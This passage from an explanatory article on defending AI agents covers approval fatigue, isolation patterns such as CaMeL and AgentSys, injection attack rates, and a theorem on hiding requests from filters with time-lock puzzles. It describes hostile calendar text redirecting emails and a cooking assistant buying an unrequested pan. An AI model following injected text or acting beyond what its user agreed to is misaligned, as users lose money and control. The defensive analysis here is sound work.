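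Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. A user who agrees to $12 of travel insurance may want it, even though nobody asked the assistant to buy it. More worryingly, 17 of 29 people in this group approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that decided on everything. However, nobody in the simulation could lose real data or money. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, after the random assignment ended.

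Human approval probably becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents spread. Developers who want people to consider each request carefully should therefore make few of them.

### Separating untrusted text from decisions

Credentials and approvals limit what an agent can do, whoever influenced it. Other designs limit the influence itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns for achieving this, each of which gives up some flexibility:

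| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a menu and doesn't read the results | Lead to the wrong item, if it is in the user's message |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change what goes into a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about that document |
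| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools | Falsify the information that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any outside data arrive | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message once the model has acted on it | Influence the action that comes before the removal |

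Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. With a fixed plan, the assistant reads the calendar and then sends one email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a second recipient or make the assistant delete anything, but it can change the text of the email. If the assistant also had to find the boss's address in an outside document, hostile text there could supply the attacker's address instead.

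In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, a system that tries to close this gap. One model turns the user's request into a program, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks whether the data may go where the program would send it. *AgentArmor* (2025) calls this information flow control. A policy could, for example, forbid emailing the schedule to an address that came from an outside document. The guarantee depends on the policy being right and on the user's own request being harmless, since the program follows that request.

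CaMeL can make an agent much less useful. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks such as managing email and booking travel, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. They compared it with an undefended agent and with their own system, AgentSys, in which separate worker agents read outside data and pass back only values in a fixed format.

| System | Tasks solved without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
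|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54% | 30.66% |
| CaMeL | 29.97% | 0.00% |
| AgentSys | 64.36% | 0.78% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but solved fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. A stronger model might write better programs and solve more tasks, so the loss may be smaller with current agents. AgentSys did not reduce the number of tasks solved and let through very few attacks, but a value in the right format can still be false, and the low attack rate was measured by its own developers. AgentSys may well be the better choice for a firm that can tolerate an occasional failure.

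Copying only part of such a design may provide no protection. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's central idea to agents that run commands on a command line. The software set a fixed policy based on the user's request and checked each command against it, but left out the rest of CaMeL. Attacks succeeded about as often as before, within measurement uncertainty. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation. One plausible explanation is that a command line can do almost anything, so a policy loose enough for useful work also allows some attacks.

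Information flow control can also reduce how often people need to approve an agent's actions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents asked for approval only when a tool call failed an information flow check. An agent without these checks needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many approvals and completed no more tasks.

### Harm that no list covers

All these limits require someone to specify in advance what the software should refuse. That is easy for "delete the production database" and hard for "send a misleading email", because a misleading email uses the same tool, credential and format as an honest one.

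Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that a user has asked to order ingredients. The recipe recommends a particular pan, so the assistant buys one. It had permission to shop, and no attacker was involved, but the user never agreed to the purchase. Catching this would require a check based on what the user wanted and whether the pan served that purpose. Siu and colleagues define ideal functions for making such judgments but acknowledge that real systems may only approximate them with rules of thumb or trained models.

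Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. An agent that may read private messages and post in public can publish a secret without exceeding either permission. Information flow control can stop this because it tracks data from one tool to the next. But an agent that may spend up to $100 at a time could still do so 50 times in a row unless its total spending is also capped. Developers can add a rule for each harmful combination they think of, but they may miss some, since 30 tools make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

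A correct rule can still fail if the software misidentifies what it covers. Yan built a system in which a model reads each tool's description and sorts the tool into categories, which the software then uses to strictly enforce rules such as "never delete". When Yan simulated "never" rules, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have.

### Why learned filters can fail

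Developers can train a filter to recognise harm they can't list. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, sets out mathematical limits on this approach. Its main theorem concerns filters that check prompts and uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method for sealing a message quickly but making it take a set amount of computing time to open.

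In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random numbers to make its choices, and the attacker can replace those numbers with a sealed message that contains the request and looks just as random. The resulting prompt reads like any other. The model constructed in the proof recovers the numbers from the prompt, opens the message and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the message in the time it has, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

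The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the filter must let innocent prompts through. It shows that some model defeats every such filter, but it doesn't show that any model in use does. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but point out that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million through Ethereum contracts.

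Another theorem shows that a filter that checks the model's answers can fail even if it runs for longer than the model. The proof relies on a definition of harm under which harmful and harmless answers are practically indistinguishable. Ball and colleagues note that building the filter is trivial if harm is easy to recognise.

The production database is an easy case because a gateway that rejects every request to delete it doesn't have to work out what the model or the user intended. The gateway also rejects legitimate deletions, so the theorem about prompts, which assumes that innocent requests must be let through, doesn't apply to it. Ball and colleagues' general conclusion that no filter outside the model can achieve safety is therefore too strong for harms that a developer can prevent by refusing a whole class of actions.

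### Guarantees or judgement

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer meaningful guarantees as long as the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. They prefer agents that do less but whose limits hold even when an attacker has fooled the model. Such limits are easier to check than the model's behaviour, because a developer can inspect a list of permissions but not every context an agent might meet.

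Ball and colleagues argue from their theorems that intelligence can't be separated from judgement, so the model itself has to recognise harm. If a filter must be as capable as the model to judge its work, somebody has to make sure the filter is safe, and it is unclear why one would use the untrusted model at all. One reply is that the checker can have a much narrower job and needn't read the attacker's text. That reply is convincing for checking who receives an email, but much less so for checking whether the email is honest.

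The case for judgement is stronger in open-ended work. Repairing a large program may require an agent to install software, run unfamiliar code and change hundreds of files, and nobody can list the right changes in advance. Of the ten applications Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through, the software engineering agent uses only one of the six patterns, the dual model. Within the limits such an agent can work under, much depends on what the model tends to do, so instructions and training still matter.

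A developer can also use limits to reduce the harm from an agent's poor judgement. If the storage system keeps everything the agent deletes for 30 days, and the agent has no permission to empty the bin or shorten that period, people can undo any deletion during that time. The software doesn't have to tell good deletions from bad ones, and the agent can tidy up without asking anyone. But somebody has to notice a bad deletion within the 30 days, and the bin doesn't help with an email that the agent has already sent.
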